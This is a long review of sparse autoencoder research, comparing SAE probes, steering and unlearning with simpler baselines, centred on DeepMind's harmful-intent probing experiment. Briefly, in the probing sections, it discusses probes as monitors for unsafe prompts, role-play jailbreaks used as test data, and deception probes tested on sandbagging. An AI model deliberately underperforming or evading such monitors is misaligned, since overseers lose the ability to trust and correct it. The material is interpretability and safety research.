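| Sources of prompts | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), an internal chat dataset, and a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake |
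| Jailbreaks | four | two others |
| Harmless rewordings | two | two others |

Most of the jailbreaks hid a harmful request inside a role-play. The harmless rewordings kept the text of a prompt but asked for something innocent, such as counting its words, so a probe that only detected alarming vocabulary would misclassify them. Where jailbreaks differed in strength, the team trained the probes on the weaker ones, which made the out-of-distribution test harder.

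The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's own conversations, so they might have lacked latents for concepts that matter mainly in chat. After disappointing early results, the team trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones on it. Both methods helped by about the same amount, so the team used the fine-tuned SAEs, which were quicker to make.

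The team also tried resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning, in case they were all "taken", and adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data, but neither change made a clear difference. Smith and colleagues find it curious that so little mattered and suggest that their set-up may have been too noisy to detect improvements.

### Results

The team measured performance by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

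The dense linear probe scored 1.0 on training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on OOD prompts, where it put only about one pair in 1,000 in the wrong order.

Probes that used a single latent did much worse and couldn't even fit the training set. Fine-tuning on chat data improved them considerably, and in some cases the best single latent came close to the dense probe out of distribution. Overall, however, fine-tuning closed only about half the gap.

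The team then tried k-sparse probes with 2 to 50 latents, choosing the latents either by the usual difference in average activation or by a regression that favours using few latents. Both methods gave similar results. With enough latents, the probes classified familiar prompts almost perfectly. Smith and colleagues say in their summary that it took about 20 latents to fit the training set, but in the results section they say that five or more largely closed the gap to the dense probe. Both figures can be right if five latents close most of the gap and a full fit takes about 20.

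On OOD prompts, the k-sparse probes lost more accuracy than the dense probe did. The team had predicted the opposite.

The dense probe scored 0.999, so no SAE probe could have beaten it by a meaningful margin. SAEs may also have contributed to that score, because the team had used latents to find and remove spurious cues from the data before training either kind of probe. Matching the dense probe would still have counted as a success, but the SAE probes did worse.

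### Probing the reconstruction

A k-sparse probe might do badly because it uses too few latents or because the SAE has lost information. To tell which, Smith and colleagues trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. The reconstruction combines all the active latents, so a lower score can't be due to the probe using too few of them. The table shows how much lower these probes scored than a probe on the original activations.

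| SAE | Loss on training prompts | Loss on held-out prompts of the same kind | Loss on OOD prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Using the reconstruction barely reduced performance on familiar prompts. On OOD prompts, it lowered AUROC from about 0.999 to 0.951 with the original SAEs and to 0.960 with the fine-tuned ones. Wrongly ordered pairs therefore rose from about 1 per 1,000 to about 50 per 1,000 with the original SAEs and 40 per 1,000 with the fine-tuned ones. Testing only on familiar prompts would have missed this problem.

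Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs discard information about harmful intent. Another possibility is that the reconstruction still contains the information, but a probe trained on familiar prompts finds a direction that doesn't transfer well.

This can happen even with the original activations, as Yoo and Skapars (2026) found in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Its AUROC was only 0.606. A probe trained on sandbagging examples reached 0.869 using just 100 directions from the same activations, so they contained relevant information that the first probe didn't use.

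### Explanations for the gap

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for why the sparse probes generalised worse, and guess that several apply at once.

Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts. If so, even a perfect SAE, with one latent for every concept the model uses, wouldn't let a sparse probe detect it well. This would be the most damaging explanation for SAEs, because people want to detect concepts like harmful intent, and better training wouldn't help. A milder version is that "harmful" is a vague category that depends on the values of whoever labels the prompts, though it would be surprising for a linear probe to generalise so well if the labels were that arbitrary.

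One commenter on the post argued that an SAE could accurately capture the model's concepts and still do worse on the test. The model might have its own concept, "schmarmful intent", that almost always agrees with the human labels but differs in some cases. A latent for that concept would match the labels less well but reveal more about how the model works. The commenter suggested testing how well SAEs predict the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse.

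Another possibility is that harmful intent is a simple combination of basic concepts, but the SAE's latents for those concepts are distorted. For example, if feature absorption had affected a general latent for violence, a sparse probe using it would miss some violent prompts. This would be a flaw in current SAEs, but designs that reduce absorption might fix it.

Alternatively, the SAE may lack some of the necessary directions, so the probe has to approximate them with the available latents. This too would be a fault of current SAEs that better training might correct. The losses from probing the reconstruction fit this explanation but could also reflect poor transfer.

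Finally, an SAE may represent spurious cues as cleanly as the true signal. In the role-play example, it could reasonably have a latent for role-play. If that latent predicts harm in the training data as well as the latent for harmful intent does, a sparse probe could use either one. If it uses the role-play latent, it will misclassify both new prompts. This explanation weakens the team's argument for sparse probes more than the case for SAEs, since a person could read the latents' descriptions and remove the irrelevant ones. The team had already done much the same by cleaning the data, which helped both kinds of probe.

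Yoo and Skapars tested this kind of selection using principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, rather than SAE latents. A language model described each of the top 100 components and rated how likely it was to reflect deception in general and not just the training scenario. They then trained a probe on the 19 highest-rated components. Its AUROC on deceptive reports about insider trading rose from 0.706 to 0.881, which closed 78% of the gap to the best selection they could find using test data. On sandbagging, it rose from 0.606 to 0.662, which closed only 25% of the gap.

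When they instead chose the components that the original probe weighted most heavily, transfer was no better than with all the activations. Smith and colleagues had also chosen latents by how well they separated the training examples. Limiting a probe to a few directions may therefore help only if the directions are chosen on some basis other than the training labels. The evidence so far comes from one model and one training set.

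Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that even a perfect SAE would make sparse probes generalise much better than dense ones. Smith and colleagues say that in hindsight they are also much less sure that it would. Nanda replies that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so if probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs, whatever the reason.

### How far the dense probe's score carries over

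Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the dense probe worked and suggested using such probes as low-compute monitors for unsafe behaviour. Nanda attributes the result to the cleaned training data, which targeted harmfulness so well that learning the right concept was the easiest way to fit them. He also thinks that jailbreaks often stop the model from refusing without stopping it from recognising that a request is harmful. But he warns against being too impressed by the 99.9% figure, because people have had little opportunity to design jailbreaks that fool probes.

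Other probes have transferred far worse. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the last-layer activations of several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on familiar data but caught only 0% to 43% of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar sets. When the researchers replaced the harmful part of a request with something innocent and kept its grammar, the classifiers still flagged most of the new prompts as malicious. They usually classified the same innocent requests correctly once the researchers had paraphrased them. The classifiers had apparently learned how harmful prompts are typically phrased.

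The two results are less contradictory than they look because the training data differed. Wang and colleagues used undisguised prompts, whereas Smith and colleagues trained on jailbreaks and on innocent requests containing harmful text. This mix probably discouraged the probe from relying on wording.

The measures also differ in that accuracy depends on the cut-off above which a probe flags a prompt, while AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In the example with six prompts, the probe flags two of the three harmful ones at a cut-off of 0.6. If every score were 0.5 lower on a new dataset, it would flag none of them at the same cut-off, but the AUROC would still be 0.89. A probe can therefore rank prompts well and still be a poor detector until someone resets the cut-off.

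*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) confirms that this is a practical problem. In four model families, probes for harmful requests worked about as well on later versions of a model as on the base model. But a cut-off chosen on one dataset didn't work well on another, and on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

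Four of the eight people who wrote the March 2025 post later co-wrote *Building production-ready probes for Gemini* (2026). *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) lists that paper among its references on detecting malicious prompts. Yoo and Skapars cite it for the finding that probes that do well on familiar data can generalise unevenly.

These limits apply to the baseline and don't improve the SAE results. But they leave open whether SAEs would have an advantage where dense probes fail, and Smith and colleagues say they can't confidently extrapolate from their experiment to all OOD settings.

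### The decision

The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" and exploring other directions, though it would keep SAEs as one of its tools. It had concluded that SAEs and related techniques were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and plausibly never would. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field was now over-invested in SAEs, since researchers' large investment had made most sense when such a transformation seemed possible. They stressed that they did not consider SAEs useless or think everyone should stop working on them.

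Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also weighed negative results from parallel studies of probing, unlearning and steering. The parallel probing study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), wasn't fully independent of the DeepMind work, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan contributed to both.

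In an exchange that Marks reposted under the announcement, Nanda gave two further reasons. First, researchers kept finding faults in SAEs, including absorption, missing features, and latents that often fail to fire when their concept is present. Second, the few successes on practical tasks seemed niche or contrived, or involved discovering something unexpected. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find uses for them.

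The team disagreed about how much weight the harmful-intent experiment deserved. Nanda would have been satisfied if SAEs had done slightly worse than probes, but he took the size of the gap to mean SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, wrote that he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general, not only SAEs.

Smith and colleagues also advised other researchers to spend much less effort on incremental improvements to the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They recommended picking a known fault in SAEs, working out its cause, and checking that a proposed change reduces it. They gave the Matryoshka SAE as an example of a promising change. They were also interested in SAEs that need less compute but are still of acceptable quality, since someone who wants a useful tool rather than a model's true concepts may not need the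 best possible reconstruction.

The team planned instead to compare different versions of a model, study models that researchers had trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering. It said it might return to SAEs if it found an especially important and tractable question, or if someone made significant progress in fixing their main faults. Nanda later told 80,000 Hours that he had written the announcement "slightly provocatively" to help shift the field's attention, and that people had often misread it as a claim that SAEs don't work.

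## Other comparisons with simpler methods

Google DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment covered one concept in one model. Other researchers have compared SAEs with simpler methods across hundreds of concepts and three kinds of task: classifying text, steering a model's output and removing knowledge from a model. SAEs usually did worse, although later work has improved their steering results. A study of 90 SAEs tested whether SAEs with better interpretability scores are also better for steering.

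### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and Engels expected SAEs to help most where a dense probe is hard to train. A thousand labelled examples can be enough for a dense probe to find a good direction, but many directions fit ten examples equally well. Limiting the probe to a few meaningful latents might then lead to a better direction.

To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks ranging from the simple, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to the obscure, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They trained probes on each prompt's last-token activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents, chosen as usual by the difference in average activation between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other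 standard classifiers, including nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

A researcher with several methods has to choose one before seeing the test data, usually by comparing scores on a separate validation set. Kantamneni and colleagues copied this procedure in a test they call the "quiver of arrows". They picked the baseline with the best validation AUC (the same measure as AUROC) and recorded its test AUC. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates, picked again, and compared the two test results. Here is an invented example:

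| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| SAE probe | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Adding the SAE probe lowers the test score from 0.89 to 0.88, because the researcher now picks it over logistic regression. If the researcher took the highest test score instead, adding a method could never hurt, and even a useless one would sometimes win by luck. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels admit in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that this misled them at first, when SAEs seemed to win on some very noisy datasets until they chose methods by validation score.

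With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The harder conditions were meant to favour SAEs:

| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
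| Label noise | up to half the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Shifted data | eight datasets with, for example, translated prompts or altered names | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression instead of using the quiver.

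One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on their French translations. It did not fire on the French phrase at all.

Smith and colleagues had suggested that sparse probes might transfer badly because some of their latents track spurious cues. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on three of the shifted tasks by having a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropping the least relevant. This raised AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third seemed to need all eight latents. The gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift, so the probes probably transferred badly mostly because relevant latents, like the one for living rooms, didn't generalize to the shifted data.

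### Eight designs and the case of an ideal SAE

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether newer SAE designs make better probes. They used the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on Gemma-2-2B, which covered eight designs from the ReLU SAE of October 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024. Reconstruction at a given sparsity improved a lot over that period, but probing performance rose only slightly, and the trend was not statistically significant. Sparse-probing scores are noisy and the comparison covered only eight designs, so a small real improvement is still possible.

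Sparsity didn't help either. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, those with a higher L0 gave better probes. The study therefore used the highest L0 available at each width in most of its experiments, even though researchers generally prefer a low L0.

A commenter on Kantamneni and colleagues' post argued that even an ideal SAE might have lost to the baselines. They had picked layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and the model may represent some of the concepts more cleanly at other layers. It may not represent others as a direction at any layer, such as whether one sentence follows from another. In these cases a dense probe can still add up hundreds of weak clues, which a probe with 16 latents can't do. A reply conceded that using one layer favours dense probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference.

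The paper acknowledges that a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Its results are therefore good evidence against using current SAEs for classification, but weaker evidence that their latents fail to match the model's features.

### SAE advantages that shrank

In *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers*, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread in October 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team had earlier reported that classifiers for biology misuse did slightly better with SAE latents as inputs than with raw activations. The team trained the classifiers on synthetic examples and tested them on several held-out datasets. It also gave some of its SAEs extra biology text so that they would learn better latents for the subject. The team asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

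Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the baseline was too weak. Anthropic's classifiers used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, so a concept mentioned early on still counted. For the baseline, Anthropic did the same with each activation coordinate. This makes sense for latents, which are supposed to stand for one thing each, but not for coordinates. Suppose a concept's strength is the first coordinate minus the second, and a prompt has two tokens with activations (3, −2) and (−1, 4). The concept's strength on the first token is 5. Taking the highest value of each coordinate gives (3, 4), which has a strength of −1 and no longer shows that the concept was present.

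An attention probe avoids this by learning two directions, v and q. Writing xₜ for the activation on token t, its output is

w₁(x₁·v) + w₂(x₂·v) + … + wₙ(xₙ·v)

The direction v measures the concept on each token. The weights w add up to 1 and are larger for tokens whose activations point along q. If the measurements on three tokens are 0, 5 and 0 and the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the output is the weighted sum, 4.

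On 60 of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues counted how often an SAE probe beat the baselines. SAE probes that read only the last token won 2.2% of the time. When the SAE probes could use the whole prompt and the baselines couldn't, the win rate rose to 19.6%. Once they added attention probes to the baselines, it fell to 8.7%. (These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, not 60, so some results may be missing.)

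They had no access to Anthropic's data, so they couldn't run an attention probe on the biology task. They showed that a weak baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are, but not that this explains Anthropic's result. They also raise the possibility that biology misuse is one of the few tasks on which SAE probes do perform better.

The same thing happened when they used SAEs to find faults in datasets. In a set of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent fired on many mislabelled ungrammatical sentences. In a set of human and AI-written texts, another latent fired mainly on punctuation, which led them to discover that the AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space. They later found both faults with ordinary logistic regression.

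SAEs kept some advantages. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent agreed with the corrected labels considerably more often than logistic regression did. Kantamneni and Engels found the work much easier with SAEs because Neuronpedia already has examples and descriptions for each latent. They also think their baseline might miss a spurious cue that was only the second or third strongest in a dataset.

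### Steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering, which adds a latent's direction to the model's activations, with other methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat models. It used two layers of each model and 500 concepts per layer, taken from Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents.

Wu and colleagues had a language model write 72 examples containing each concept, paired them with 72 ordinary responses, and trained the supervised methods on both groups. The simplest of these methods, difference of means, averages the activations on each group and subtracts the ordinary average from the concept average. If activations average (3, 1) on texts about baseball and (1, 1) on other texts, the difference is (2, 0), so the steering direction is the first coordinate. The prompting baseline instead has a language model write an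 instruction to include the concept, and puts it before the user's request.

A second language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. In one example from a later study, a model steered towards alcohol was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then warned about excessive drinking. The answer's ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gave a score of 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

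AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Steering score | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from the paper that learns one direction for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
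| SAE latent that the description came from | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAEs on steering. Difference of means beat SAEs by much less, and at layer 31 of the larger model SAEs did almost as well, scoring 0.140 to its 0.158. Several supervised methods, including linear probes, steered worse than SAEs.

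Choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection, which suggests that many of the original descriptions were poor. These latents still did only about as well as a classifier that counts words, which scored 0.914, and they steered no better than the original latents. Linear probes were among the best at detection and among the worst at steering. A direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it doesn't necessarily make the model write about that concept.

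The main weakness of AxBench is its reliance on automatic descriptions of latents. If a description is wrong, the supervised methods are unaffected because they train on examples of the described concept, but the SAE steers towards what the latent actually represents, and the judge marks this as a failure. Wu and colleagues accept that the poor SAE results are at least partly due to these descriptions, which often refer to particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

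### Choosing latents by their effect on output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blame poor steering results on the choice of latents. They distinguish latents that respond to certain words in the input from latents that make the model produce certain words. Few latents do both. One latent at layer 8 of a Gemma model responded to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no relevant effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over. A latent at layer 22 promoted words for hair, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose "hair was a mess".

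They measure a latent's effect with an *output score*. They first find the 20 tokens the latent should promote by comparing its direction with the direction the model uses to produce each token. They then amplify the latent while the model continues the phrase "In my experience," which is neutral. The score is the rise in the probability of the best-ranked of these tokens, with a small adjustment for its rank. It was 0.81 for the hair latent and 0.000005 for the "primary" latent.

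Arad and colleagues then reran part of AxBench on the larger model and dropped latents with low output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported it | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported it | 1.075 | 1.072 |

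They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that figure compares their selected latents with AxBench's original scores. Their own rerun without selection already scored higher than the original, which they attribute to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. Compared with the rerun, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

AxBench assigns one latent to each concept, so dropping latents with low output scores also drops their concepts from the SAE average, while the baselines' averages still include every concept. Selecting latents this way doesn't help a user who wants to steer towards one of the dropped concepts. It does show that some latents steer well and that researchers can identify them with only one run of the model per latent.

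A retest in May 2026, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), improved the descriptions instead. It used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen looked for latents that fired often on posts with a given tag and rarely on others, removed those with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs for each forum. On several forums, these latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. The latents still did worse than prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels.

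Most of the gain seems to have come from the matching, because steering got only modestly worse when Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score. They also tried 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions, and these did about as badly as AxBench had reported. AxBench's low figures were therefore probably not due to chance, but they reflect the poor descriptions as well as the latents.

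The title's claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" is stronger than the paper's evidence. The method selected the 50 concepts tested for each forum, while the LoRA and difference-of-means scores came from different concepts in AxBench. Nobody ran those baselines on the Stack Exchange topics, where their scores might have improved as prompting's did. The approach also didn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well. However, the judge seems to have marked some successes as failures. For example, it gave a concept rating of 0 to a response steered towards Spain that contained Spanish text.

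Other ways of selecting latents may do better still. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best method. When a concept is split over several latents, those that point in a similar direction to a probe for the concept tend to steer about equally well, so adding them to the selection could help.

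### Removing hazardous knowledge

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two small Gemma chat models. They used the same procedure as SAEBench's unlearning test, setting biology latents to a negative value whenever they fired. They compared it with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on the unwanted subject and preserve them elsewhere.

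A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by luck, so Farrell and colleagues used only questions that the original model got right in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 13.5% of the 1,273 hazardous-biology questions.

In Farrell and colleagues' case study, setting a latent to zero had no noticeable effect, but setting it to a negative value did. Doing this to 10 to 20 latents removed a large share of the targeted knowledge. At similar levels of removal, the SAE method did more damage than RMU to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but it increased the model's loss on ordinary web text less. They concluded that SAEs or the way of intervening on them would have to improve before the method could compete with fine-tuning.

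Some of the effect may not depend on what the latents mean. In one check, the chosen latents still determined when to intervene, but the activations were pushed along the directions of random latents. On the newer model, this removed much less knowledge and did more harm to ordinary text than using the chosen latents' own directions. On the older model, it worked just as well, which suggests that disrupting the model at the right moment was enough there.

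The study is small, and neither method clearly erases knowledge. The SAE method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the knowledge is still there. After RMU, the model chose option A on 62% of questions. Farrell and colleagues also cite work by Arditi and Chughtai that recovered much of the removed knowledge by deleting a single direction from the activations. A later paper, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), claims that a modified SAE method keeps more of the harmless knowledge than either method.

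### Interpretability scores and steering across 90 SAEs

These comparisons test SAEs against other methods, but they don't show whether the SAE with the best interpretability score is also the most useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this for steering in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), using five designs and six sparsity levels (L0 from about 50 to 820). For each SAE, they measured SAEBench's automated interpretability score and an AxBench steering score averaged over 100 latents.

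They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of SAEs, one checks whether the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steers better. Ignoring ties,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's τ between the rankings of 90 SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance was 0.298, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The more interpretable SAE was therefore better for steering in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

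Sparsity may partly explain even this modest correlation. Among SAEs with the same L0, the average correlation was only 0.165, with a 95% confidence interval that just included zero. It was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and slightly negative for those with an L0 of 520 or more. However, Jørgensen and Hansen found that SAEs with low and high L0 worked about equally well for steering.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the comparison using only latents that are good for steering. To find these, they amplified each latent and measured the change in −log p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. If amplifying a latent raises p from 0.2 to 0.6, −log p falls from 1.61 to 0.51, a change of −1.10. They ranked latents by the size of this change in either direction, tried several subsets and kept the one that steered best for each SAE.

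| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in next-token probability | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports the new method's advantage over the output score as 52.5%, which is the difference in percentage points between the two methods' average gains over unselected latents. Based on the scores in the table, the new method is 13% to 41% better than the output score.

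After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering dropped to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. The more interpretable SAE was better at steering in about 54% of pairs. A researcher who plans to select latents would gain almost nothing by choosing an SAE for its interpretability score.

The weaker correlation after selection doesn't show that the best steering latents are hard to interpret. The steering score now covered only a small subset of each SAE's latents, but the interpretability score still covered the whole SAE. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the interpretability of individual latents with how well each one steers. Keeping the best of several subsets also adds some chance variation to each SAE's steering score, which would weaken any correlation. The confidence intervals before and after selection (0.16 to 0.42 and −0.06 to 0.22) overlap,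 so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Concepts that someone has already named

All of these tasks start from an already named concept, which favours supervised methods. A dense probe or a difference of means builds a new direction for whatever concept the labels describe, while an SAE is limited to the latents it already has. This disadvantage was probably greatest in the 113 probing datasets, because an SAE may not have a few latents for a concept such as front-page headlines. In AxBench, each concept came from the description of an existing latent, so the SAE should at least have had a suitable latent. It did badly partly because the descriptions were wrong, and Jørgensen and Hansen needed thousands of tagged posts to find better ones.

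The handicap can't explain the weak correlation that Wang and colleagues found, since they compared SAEs only with each other.

SAEs can be trained without labeled examples, but this advantage is smaller now that language models can write the examples. In AxBench, each example cost less than $0.00006, so the 144 examples for a concept cost less than a cent. An SAE therefore saves a researcher very little when they can already name the concept they want. It could save far more when nobody knows what to look for, but then there are no labels to score it against.

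## Where sparse autoencoders have helped, and what the failures show

SAEs have done worse than other methods in most comparisons where a researcher names a concept and then tries to detect it, steer towards it or remove it. They have mostly succeeded where nobody had named the concept in advance, such as in looking for faults in a dataset or investigating a model with a hidden objective. In several of these cases, researchers later found a simpler method that did about as well. Researchers disagree about whether such results count against SAEs or against interpretability in general.

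### Finding faults in datasets

SAE probes lost in Google DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment, but an SAE helped the team in a small way while it was preparing the prompts. A latent for question marks showed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe trained on that data could have scored well just by detecting questions.

Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find faults in datasets, but then found the same faults with logistic regression. Marks considers this baseline arguably an interpretability technique too, because the researcher has to work out what the classifier responds to. In his view, the result mostly shifts credit from SAEs to another interpretability method.

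### Generating hypotheses about text

The best-tested success is in social science. A researcher may have thousands of headlines with their click rates and want to know what makes people click. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, propose a method called HypotheSAEs:

1. Convert each text into an embedding, a single vector that represents the whole text, and train a small SAE on the embeddings.
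2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that leaves only 20 latents in use.
3. Have a language model compare texts on which a latent fires strongly with texts on which it fires weakly, and describe the difference. Each description is a hypothesis, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

The method relies on a description being about as predictive as its latent. Movva and colleagues measure predictiveness by the separation score S, the difference between the average outcome when the latent fires and when it doesn't. For an outcome between 0 and 1, they prove that replacing the latent with its description changes S by at most

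δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the latent and without the concept)

Suppose a latent fires on 10% of political speeches, and 65% of those are by Republicans, compared with 50% of the rest. Its separation score is 0.15. If the description also fits 10% of speeches and matches the latent with 95% precision and recall, δ is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06, so the description's score must be at least 0.09. With 84% precision and recall, δ is about 0.18, and the bound no longer guarantees a positive score. The descriptions in the experiments had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.84, so the evidence for the method comes from testing the hypotheses on new texts.

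Movva and colleagues did this with headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. A language model marked which held-out texts fitted each description, and they used a regression to test whether each hypothesis predicted the outcome in a model that also included the other 19.

| Method | Significant hypotheses, out of 60 | Cost on the speeches |
|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | $1.29 |
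| Best version of the same method without an SAE | 30 | not given |
| NLParam, which trains a network to predict the outcome and labels its neurons | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic, which groups texts by topic | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC, which asks a language model to propose hypotheses from examples | 20 | $11.02 |

NLParam and HypoGeniC were too expensive to run on all the reviews and speeches, so they ran on samples of 20,000. The smaller samples don't explain the whole gap, because on the headlines, where both could use all the training data, HypotheSAEs produced 15 significant hypotheses and the next best method produced 5.

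The version without an SAE is the strongest baseline by number of hypotheses, and comparison with it shows that the SAE itself contributed a good deal. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, but it relied partly on hypotheses that restated the task, such as that the reviewer was disappointed. The comparison used language models from 2024, and newer ones might propose better hypotheses without an SAE.

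Other researchers have extended the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers account for other variables when selecting latents, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar approach to find signs of AI-written text. These results are useful, but they are about patterns in text and don't show that SAEs can reveal how a language model produces its answers.

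### Removing a bias from a classifier

Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT in 2024 to show that SAEs can improve a classifier when the training data are biased. SAEBench's test for spurious correlation removal is based on SHIFT, and both use biased biographies of nurses and professors as training data. SHIFT finds the latents that most affect the classifier, and a person judges which of them are irrelevant to the profession. Those latents are set to zero, and the classifier can then be trained further on the same biased data.

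*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that much simpler methods work on this task. Ten of the 55 latents that SHIFT removed came from the embedding layer, where the model hasn't yet processed each token's context. Removing those ten accounted for most of the improvement. The post's other baseline deletes pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training, without using an SAE.

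| Method | Accuracy on unbiased data | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 63% | not given |
| SHIFT, 55 latents | 88.5% | 76% |
| Only the 10 embedding latents | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 latents | 84% | 58.5% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93% | not given |
| Gendered words deleted, layer 4 | 86.5% | not given |
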